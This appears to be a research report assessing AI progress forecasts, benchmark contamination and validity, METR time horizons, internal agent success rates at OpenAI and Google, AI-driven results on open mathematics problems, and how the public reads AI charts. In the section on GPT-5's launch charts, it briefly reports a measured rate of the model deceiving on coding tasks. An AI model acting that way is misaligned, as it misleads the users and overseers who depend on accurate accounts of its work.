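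Forecasts of time horizons did worse, although measurement error may account for part of the gap. Cotra's January estimate of 24 hours differs from the later figure of 40 hours by a factor of 1.7. ErnestScribbler put the systematic error in the human times at a factor of 2.3, so Cotra's estimate may not have been a real miss. The seven-month trend was too low by a factor of four and the single S-curve by a factor of more than ten, and these misses are much harder to attribute to measurement error.

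No simple correction would have fixed these forecasts, because the direction of the errors changed. A forecaster who learned from 2022 to expect faster progress would have been inclined to trust *AI 2027*, and if that experience then led them to distrust fast forecasts, they would have predicted too little progress for 2026. The cases also overlap, since all the misses on 2026 time horizons reflect the same run of strong models from Opus 4.6 onwards. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and a dozen cases are too few to calculate how often a given method will be right.

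The stated ranges were a better guide to the uncertainty than the central estimates. SWE-bench Verified scores reached 90% within the interval that Pimpale and colleagues predicted, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon was at the upper end of Cotra's range. But Pimpale and colleagues' interval for when AI would match experts on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for planning a year or two ahead.

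## Do higher scores mean better performance on new problems and real work?

A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark score exactly and still be wrong about what the model will be able to do. Leading models usually do almost as well on new questions of the same kind as on the benchmark itself, but much worse on real jobs. In pure mathematics, however, models soon achieved more than forecasters would have expected from benchmark scores.

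### Questions the model has seen before

*Contamination* means that a model's training data contained a test's questions or answers. It easily happens by accident, because language models learn from huge collections of web text, and the web is full of popular benchmarks, their answer keys and people discussing both. If a model can truly solve a share s of the questions and remembers the answers to a random share c of them, its score is

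c + (1 − c)s.

A model that can solve 60% of the questions and has memorized 20% of the answers scores 68%, while one that can solve 90% and has memorized the same share scores 92%. Memorization adds 8 points to the weaker model's score and 2 to the stronger one's, so the gap between them looks smaller.

The standard way to detect whether models have trained on a benchmark's questions is to write new ones of the same kind and difficulty and see whether scores fall. In 2024, Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues at Scale AI created GSM1k by having people write about 1,200 school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, which had been public since 2021. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and in several model families, models of almost every size scored lower. Models that assigned higher probability to the wording of GSM8K's questions tended to drop further, as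 one would expect if they had trained on them. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

GSM1k was large enough that, for a model scoring around 80%, a drop of more than about 3 points between the two tests is unlikely to be chance. Most newer fresh tests are much smaller. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs that models had trained on the 2024 AIME problems. But each AIME has only 30 questions, so a model that can solve 90% of such questions could get scores 15 points apart in two years' tests by chance. A drop by one model is therefore weak evidence, and their finding depends on a pattern across many models.

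Evaluators can also check directly whether a model has memorized a benchmark. In its early-2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI prompted its own GPT-5.2 and leading models from Anthropic and Google for details of the benchmark's programming tasks. For at least some tasks, each model could reproduce the original human-written fix or specific wording from the task description. This explains how a model can pass a task whose checks require an unstated function name. It doesn't show how much memorization raised the models' scores, because they might have fixed some of the same bugs without it.

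Developers of benchmarks can also guard against contamination by keeping questions secret. Epoch AI built FrontierMath from unpublished problems for this reason, according to *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, although the protection was incomplete because OpenAI owned most of them. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a better test because its organisers choose new problems every year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard there in mid-2025, as djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. Contamination can't explain those results, though it can inflate the score on an old public test by several points.

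### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A model that does well on fresh questions has shown that it can answer that type of question. Whether this amounts to "reasoning" or "coding" is a matter of construct validity, which benchmark makers have mostly neglected. Bean and colleagues, with the help of 29 expert reviewers, examined 445 benchmark papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences from 2018 to 2024. The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics* reports that almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

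About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were vague or disputed, so only about 40% of the benchmarks had a clear and settled one. About 61% tested a composite skill, such as acting as an agent, which requires a model to recognise what the user wants and to produce output in the right structure. Few tested the parts separately, so a low score doesn't show which part failed. GSM8K has a milder form of this problem. It is meant to test mathematical reasoning, but a model can also lose points by misreading the word problem.

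The choice of questions causes further problems. About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data was easiest to get. About 38% reused material from human exams or other existing sources. An exam that bans calculators, for example, uses numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model does arithmetic with awkward numbers. Only 16% of the papers used a statistical test to compare models.

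Only about 10% of the benchmarks used tasks people actually do with these models. Another 29% used nothing but artificial tasks.

The review gives obscure benchmarks the same weight as famous ones, and its coverage ends in 2024, before most of the agent tests that developers now advertise. A poorly defined test can still rank models correctly, because a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. The review therefore doesn't show that the scores are useless, but it does show that forecasting a 90% score on a reasoning benchmark is not the same as forecasting that AI will be 90% of the way to any particular goal.

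### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The best recent evidence on real work comes from the developers' own staff. OpenAI's researchers hand much of their programming and analysis to AI agents, and the company has begun to publish how often the agents succeed. For *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), an AI classifier examined sessions whose outcome could be established, judged whether the agent succeeded, and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours.

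A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the report's estimates for tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. The last column of the table shows the predictions of a METR-style curve for a model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, roughly that of GPT-6 Astra, assuming its 80% horizon is one-fifth as long.

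| Time a person would need | Success, March 2026 | Success, October 2026 | Predicted from a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 91% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 84% |

Agents fail about half of the tasks that the benchmark suggests they should almost always complete, yet they are improving quickly. Fitting METR's curve to the four success rates, using the middle of each band (2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale), gives a rough estimate of OpenAI's internal time horizon. The 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% estimates are shaky because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data, but they suggest that agents became able to do many more tasks without becoming much more dependable.

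The change over time is also hard to interpret because, as The Rundown AI notes, the mix of tasks changed, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. On the other hand, people who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. If OpenAI still leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome, as it did in September, the figures probably overrepresent work that is easy to check.

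The average also combines very uneven results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

Agents that rarely succeed without help can still be useful, because a researcher can correct them halfway through. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. But in interviews, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop".

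Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, reaches a more cautious conclusion. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but notes that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. This is compatible with OpenAI's data, because faster coding speeds up a project only until it has to wait for something else, such as computing power or a person's decision.

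### Are time horizons 33 times too long?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) uses both companies' data to argue that forecasters have been extending the wrong trend. He converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizons METR would be expected to measure, then compares these with the horizons implied by the companies' own task data. At 80% success, the converted horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario gives ratios of 111 and 114.

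Those ratios compare each internal horizon with an estimate for a matching model. Naam also compares both internal horizons with the overall frontier on 1 September 2026, whose converted 80% horizon is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's October success rates imply a horizon of 16 minutes, which is close to the 12 minutes here.

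The 26.7-hour figure looks too high. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is more likely 7 to 10 hours, which is 35 to 50 times OpenAI's internal horizon. The smaller ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore more credible.

Even these may reflect how people measure time as much as they reflect AI. METR measures task length by how long people new to the code take, and in its small comparison such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. OpenAI describes its task lengths only as the estimated time a human would take. If it means one of its own researchers, one of its hours could equal 5 to 18 of METR's, and Naam's factor of 33 would shrink to about 2 to 7.

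Naam's addendum responds to three objections, one of which is that some real tasks are impossible. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but many office tasks can't be done because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. Suppose 15% of the tasks in the data were impossible. An agent would then have to complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. On a curve whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the 94% horizon is a fifth of the 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore make the measured 80% horizon five times shorter without any difference in ability. If they made up more than 20% of the data, there would be no 80% horizon.

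The Epoch index may also be a poor basis for the conversion. This would matter more if the converted horizons disagreed with METR's measurements, but the matched ones imply about six and a half hours, near the bottom of the range for GPT-6 Astra.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. That figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's success rates, because "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. METR also examined Anthropic's internal evidence. It estimated that the company's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to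 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, which Naam calls irresponsible.

Naam is right on the practical point that anyone who extends METR's trend line to predict when a manager can hand over a week's work and get it back finished is likely to name too early a date. The size of the error is unclear, because differences in how time was measured and the inclusion of impossible tasks could account for most of the 33-fold gap.

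### Do programmers finish sooner?

A more direct test is to time people working with and without AI. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

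The developers took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. At the time, the best models were fixing more than 60% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, so a forecaster who relied on that score, or on the developers' own impressions, would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

METR began a second trial later in 2025 and updated its findings in February 2026. Developers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time AI saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't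 want to do them without AI, and AI probably helped most on those tasks. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

The first result applies to experts using tools that are now old on code they knew extremely well. It is still the best evidence that people can work more slowly with a tool that scores well on benchmarks, even when they are enthusiastic about it. The second trial suggests improvement since then, but the people who benefited most had partly opted out of being measured.

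### Work that nobody can check automatically

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

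METR's recent tests fit this view. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Benchmarks consist almost entirely of verifiable tasks because someone has to grade the answers, usually with a program. Benchmark scores could therefore keep rising while open-ended work improved slowly or not at all.

OpenAI's data complicates this explanation. A program can test code for running a model, at least in part, yet agents failed three-quarters of the complex tasks of that kind. Benchmark tasks also come with a complete description and a clean starting point, while in a large company, much of what an agent needs to know may be in another team's code or not written down.

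### Open problems in mathematics

Benchmark scores can also greatly understate how well models perform on new problems, as mathematics shows. In December 2026, djbinder found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic resolved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's internal Claude models.

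The count ranks problems by how often papers mention them, which guards well against picking problems to suit the result, because mathematicians wrote about them for their own reasons. The ranking favours famous problems that many people have tried, which should, if anything, make the list harder. But each problem counts once regardless of its depth, and the figure of 32 covers all problems resolved in those months, including those resolved by people with heavy AI assistance.

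Much of the surge came from 372 results that OpenAI published in a single release on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined them four days later. OpenAI described 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after finding a sign error and repaired 14 others.

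Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, where a fast computer has an obvious advantage. djbinder also found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Mathematics benchmarks had shown very fast improvement, until scores on AIME 2025 reached 100% and could rise no further. FrontierMath has harder problems, and in late 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest of them for at least several years. Neither test could directly show when models would start solving open problems, because a benchmark question normally needs an answer that somebody already knows.

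The success rate is also misleading here. OpenAI's model produced its 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. On an ordinary benchmark, that would be a very low score. Yet even a model with a 1% success rate would solve about 40 of the 4,000 problems, which would be an extraordinary year for mathematics. On a test of 50 equally hard problems, the same model would have a 60% chance of scoring zero.

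Low success rates are tolerable in mathematics because failures cost little. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Even if every failed attempt cost as much, each success would cost only about $1,000 to $11,000 in total. A proof checker can then identify many of the successes automatically. An OpenAI researcher who delegates an afternoon's work to an agent has no such checker and may spend much of the afternoon finding out whether the agent succeeded.

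METR's curve would have been no better a guide. If a typical open problem would take people 20 working years, or 40,000 hours, the curve that predicted 91% success on short tasks at OpenAI predicts 0.3% for a model with a 40-hour horizon. OpenAI's model solved 6% in full, about 20 times the predicted rate. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 20 years is a guess and the model was unreleased and may have had a longer horizon. Still, the curve can evidently be too pessimistic about problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, even though it was too optimistic about an afternoon of routine research.

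These proofs may take a while to affect anything outside mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. His example in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) is a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, whose theoretical advantage is far too small to notice on any real input. He has no doubt that some of the ideas will lead to practical uses once mathematicians understand them.

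## How do announced scores and charts shape public belief about progress?

Many people misread logarithmic charts, and several experiments have measured how badly. It is much less clear whether charts and scores change what people believe about AI. The experiments described here were about epidemics and animal populations, so applying their results to AI charts takes some guesswork.

### Can people read a logarithmic chart?

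Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US adults a chart of the country's COVID-19 deaths. Half saw a linear vertical axis and half saw a logarithmic one. The researchers then asked in which of two six-day periods deaths had increased more. According to their summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, 84% of the linear group and 41% of the logarithmic group answered correctly, yet both groups were about equally confident. The study's regression results imply that 92% and 10%, respectively, correctly answered a similar question about an invented disease.

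Scientists also misread logarithmic graphs. *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of Ecological Society of America members that received 988 responses. On an overall measure, 93% read the graphs correctly when both axes were linear and 56% when both were logarithmic. An early report of the survey, *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers* (2017), covers the question closest to debates about AI progress: whether a change is speeding up, steady or slowing down. Of the respondents, 91% answered correctly on linear graphs and 30% on logarithmic ones.

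AI charts usually have dates on the horizontal axis and a logarithmic scale only on the vertical axis, so these percentages may not apply exactly to them. According to Menge's blog post *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, the ecologists' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them. A journal rejected an earlier version of the paper partly because a referee had misread its logarithmic axes.

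### Predicting growth

People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, because they expect a quantity to keep rising by similar amounts when it is rising by a constant percentage. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an invented epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The volunteers underestimated most on linear charts whose axis extended far above the current number of cases. On logarithmic charts, their estimates were about right for the slowest-growing virus, which spread at 31% a day. The researchers had explained logarithmic scales beforehand, and newspaper readers may not get such an explanation.

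Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, found the opposite effect, with larger average errors in predictions made from logarithmic charts. They tested 266 people with real COVID-19 data and another 403 with data from an invented country. Most predictions were too low (77% in the first experiment and 72% in the second). The difference in average error was not significant in the preregistered analysis, which the researchers later judged unsuitable for data with such extreme outliers. In the second experiment, skill with numbers mattered more than the axis. The logarithmic axis added about 900 cases to the average error, while each extra correct answer on a ten-question numeracy test was associated with an error about 1,600 cases smaller.

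*Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas et al., 2023) offers a good explanation for the conflicting results. The researchers gave 95 university students in Vilnius a chart of invented COVID-19 cases in three countries, with either a linear or logarithmic axis.

| Question | Correct on the linear chart | Correct on the logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases were there on a given day? | 86% | 42% |
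| In which of two periods did cases increase more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between two countries change? | 93% | 54% |
| Which country's path will a third country follow? | 60% | 96% |

The students read amounts better on the linear chart, but the logarithmic chart was better for recognising that two countries were on the same path at different stages. When predicting the number of cases, they guessed too low on the linear chart and too high on the logarithmic one. A short lesson reduced the errors on both scales. Computer science students did no better than language students before the lesson, but they learned more from it.

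If AI charts work the same way, a logarithmic chart of time horizons should help readers see that the trend is exponential but make them worse at judging how much the latest model added. Plain numbers may be better than a chart. In *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022) found across three experiments with 1,565 people in total that those who saw a table forecast more accurately than those who saw a line graph of the same data, although the graph readers were more confident.

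### Does misreading a chart change people's opinions?

Studies conflict on how a chart's scale affects opinion. An earlier version of Ryan and Evers's paper, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, reports that people who saw logarithmic charts considered COVID-19 less dangerous and were less supportive of measures against it. Romano and colleagues report that people who saw the linear chart worried more and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but supported the closures less strongly and expected to wear masks less often.

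These effects on opinion are weaker than they look. An unadjusted comparison of Romano and colleagues' two groups shows no statistically significant difference in worry about the health crisis, views on closing and reopening businesses, mask-wearing or support for a tax to pay for masks. The effects appear only after the researchers adjust for people's other answers, including whether they had understood the chart. But the type of chart strongly affected understanding, so the adjustment can create differences that the random assignment did not produce.

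Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, showed 2,500 Canadians a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. The three groups did not differ in their support for staying at home or in when they expected to return to work. Support had little room to rise, since 54% chose 10 out of 10. The researchers suggest that people had already formed firm opinions, or had seen so many charts that one more made no difference.

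Opinions about AI may be easier to change, because fewer people have thought hard about benchmark trends than had thought about lockdowns in April 2020. This is a guess, and the experiments give no reason to assume that misreading a chart leads to a wrong opinion about what it depicts.

### What the press passes on

Most people hear about a new model from the news or social media. Baack and colleagues summarise two studies of AI coverage with different conclusions. Nielsen found that industry sources tend to lead the coverage, and that journalists often take their claims about what AI can do at face value. Magalhães and Smit studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*, and found that reporting does not necessarily fuel hype. They say the newspapers present AI's impact as inevitable but its exact path as disputed.

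The two findings are partly compatible, since a newspaper can repeat a company's claims about its product while quoting critics on where the technology is heading. Both studies concern AI coverage in general, so they don't show how accurately journalists report benchmark scores. Some errors are easy to find, such as the Axios report that changed Anthropic's "nearly all tested benchmarks" to all of them.

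Small reporting errors can also hide an acceleration. Newsroom America gave the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, but the correct figure is seven. Compared with METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the wrong figure makes progress look only 11% faster than before, when the correct one makes it look almost twice as fast.

### Bars that don't match the numbers

OpenAI presented GPT-5 in a livestream on 7 August 2025, with a bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified. The bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, labelled 52.8%, was taller than the bar for the older o3, labelled 69.1%. The o3 bar was also the same height as the GPT-4o bar, labelled 30.8%. Viewers soon mocked the chart as a "chart crime". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "mega chart screwup" on X and said the version on the company's blog was correct.

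The SWE-bench chart made GPT-5's lower setting look better than o3, although it scored 16.3 points worse. A second chart in the livestream erred in the other direction, showing the model's rate of deceptive behaviour on coding tasks as 50.0%, while OpenAI's blog post gave 16.5%. Because one error helped GPT-5 and the other hurt it, carelessness explains them better than a plan to exaggerate.

Viewers could catch these mistakes because each bar had a number on it. A less obvious choice by OpenAI, such as leaving out a benchmark, could mislead more people because viewers could not have noticed it.

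A year later, Elon Musk posted a chart captioned "AI is a supersonic tsunami". *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means* (Novak, 2026) describes blue bars growing from July 2023 to July 2026, with no vertical axis. Novak could not tell whether the bars represented spending, data centres or a benchmark. Viewers could learn that Musk thinks AI is growing very fast, but not what is growing or by how much.

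### How people misread the METR chart

METR's chart of time horizons has spread far beyond the people who use it for forecasting. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called it the most misunderstood graph in AI, in an article that METR recommended as "particularly nuanced". The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph". Thompson thinks that when a measure becomes a meme, it gains popularity but loses precision.

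In January 2026, METR published a list of common misreadings of the time horizon, written by one of the original paper's main authors. The time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the most basic misreading is that it refers to how long an AI system can work on its own.

Another mistake is to treat a model's time horizon as precise. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One author had no idea whether the true value was closer to 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little sense in caring whether a new model beat the previous record by 10% or 20%.

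People also apply the time horizon to work it doesn't cover. One author estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. In software, OpenAI found that the prices of tasks in its SWE-Lancer benchmark, which should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, did not correlate with a model's success rate.

An employer's most costly mistake would be to assume that AI can take over every task shorter than its time horizon. The main chart uses a 50% success rate for that horizon, but some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more. Faisal's headline *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* encourages this mistake because "can finish" suggests much more than an even chance.

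Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double how much work AI takes over. Suppose an engineer has to step in four times during a project, for 15 minutes each time. If a better model needs only two interventions, but each takes 25 minutes because the remaining problems are harder, the engineer's time falls only from 60 minutes to 50.

#### An impression of acceleration

Lee thinks the chart, and especially the 12-hour result for Claude Opus 4.6, did a lot to create the impression in early 2026 that AI progress was accelerating. He pointed out that the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the acceleration was real. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to about eight or 20 hours. Becker's colleague David Rein stressed on Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

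Lee's caution was reasonable at the time, but METR's later results also point to faster progress. People who concluded from the Opus 4.6 result that AI was accelerating were probably right, though one noisy estimate was weak evidence for it.

Critics disagree about how much of the chart to believe. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to its contrived tasks and to the small, biased group of people METR timed. The article treats the chart's "memetic energy" as a sign that even experts can accept flawed research if it looks rigorous and supports a popular story. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times barely changes the doubling time, so the objection about the timed group is stronger against individual horizons than against the trend. Unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem for anyone who uses the trend to predict real work.

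MIT Technology Review covered the subject again in November 2026, when METR updated the chart. According to Newsroom America's summary, the magazine blamed the frequent misreadings on the complexity of METR's measures.

### How the same progress can look fast or slow

The tests a developer chooses to publish can distort people's impression of progress in either direction.

Progress looks slow to people who follow a saturated test. Lee gives MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, a total gain of less than 4 points. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A reader who looked only at MMLU could easily think that AI had stalled just before scores on AIME 2025 rose sharply.

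Developers have since stopped reporting MMLU and now report scores on tests with more room for improvement. In the earlier example of steady progress, the annual gain on a fixed test shrank from 23 points to 7. If the developer switched to a harder test each year, so that the old model scored 38% and the new one 62%, readers would see a gain of 24 points every time. Because progress in this example is steady, the changing tests reflect its pace more accurately than the fixed one.

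Publishing only the largest gains makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose each new model is 2 points better than the last on average, but the developer publishes only the six largest gains from 15 benchmarks. With the 4-point spread used in the earlier example of selection, the average published gain is 5.7 points. This bias adds up across releases, whereas a constant bias in the scores themselves would not change the slope of a trend line. A reader who remembers only the published gains would think that five releases had added 28 points, when they had added 10.

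Pass-or-fail results can also hide progress. METR found that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful, but that result alone doesn't show whether the models improved. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

### Do scores change beliefs, purchases or investments?

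There is little evidence on how announced scores and charts shape public belief about progress. Baack and colleagues write that the benchmarks companies highlight are "likely to shape public perception". This is plausible, but their study recorded what companies published and did not measure readers' beliefs.

The clearest cases of a published result changing someone's belief involve specialists. METR's result for Opus 4.6, for example, led Cotra to raise her forecast sharply. But she works at METR and knew how uncertain the result was, so her reaction is a poor guide to what a casual reader would conclude.

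The main difficulty in measuring how scores affect buyers and investors is that a launch also includes new prices, new features and a marketing campaign, often within days of a rival's release. If sales or a share price then rise, the scores may have had little to do with it. Customers can also try the model themselves, so a good model could have both high scores and high sales even if nobody read the scores.

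Researchers could separate these effects by showing randomly chosen groups the same announcement with different charts or with no scores. They should ask participants how impressed they are and also ask for a forecast that can be checked later, such as the record score on a given test in a year. Otherwise, the experiment could show that scores change beliefs without showing whether the new beliefs are more accurate.
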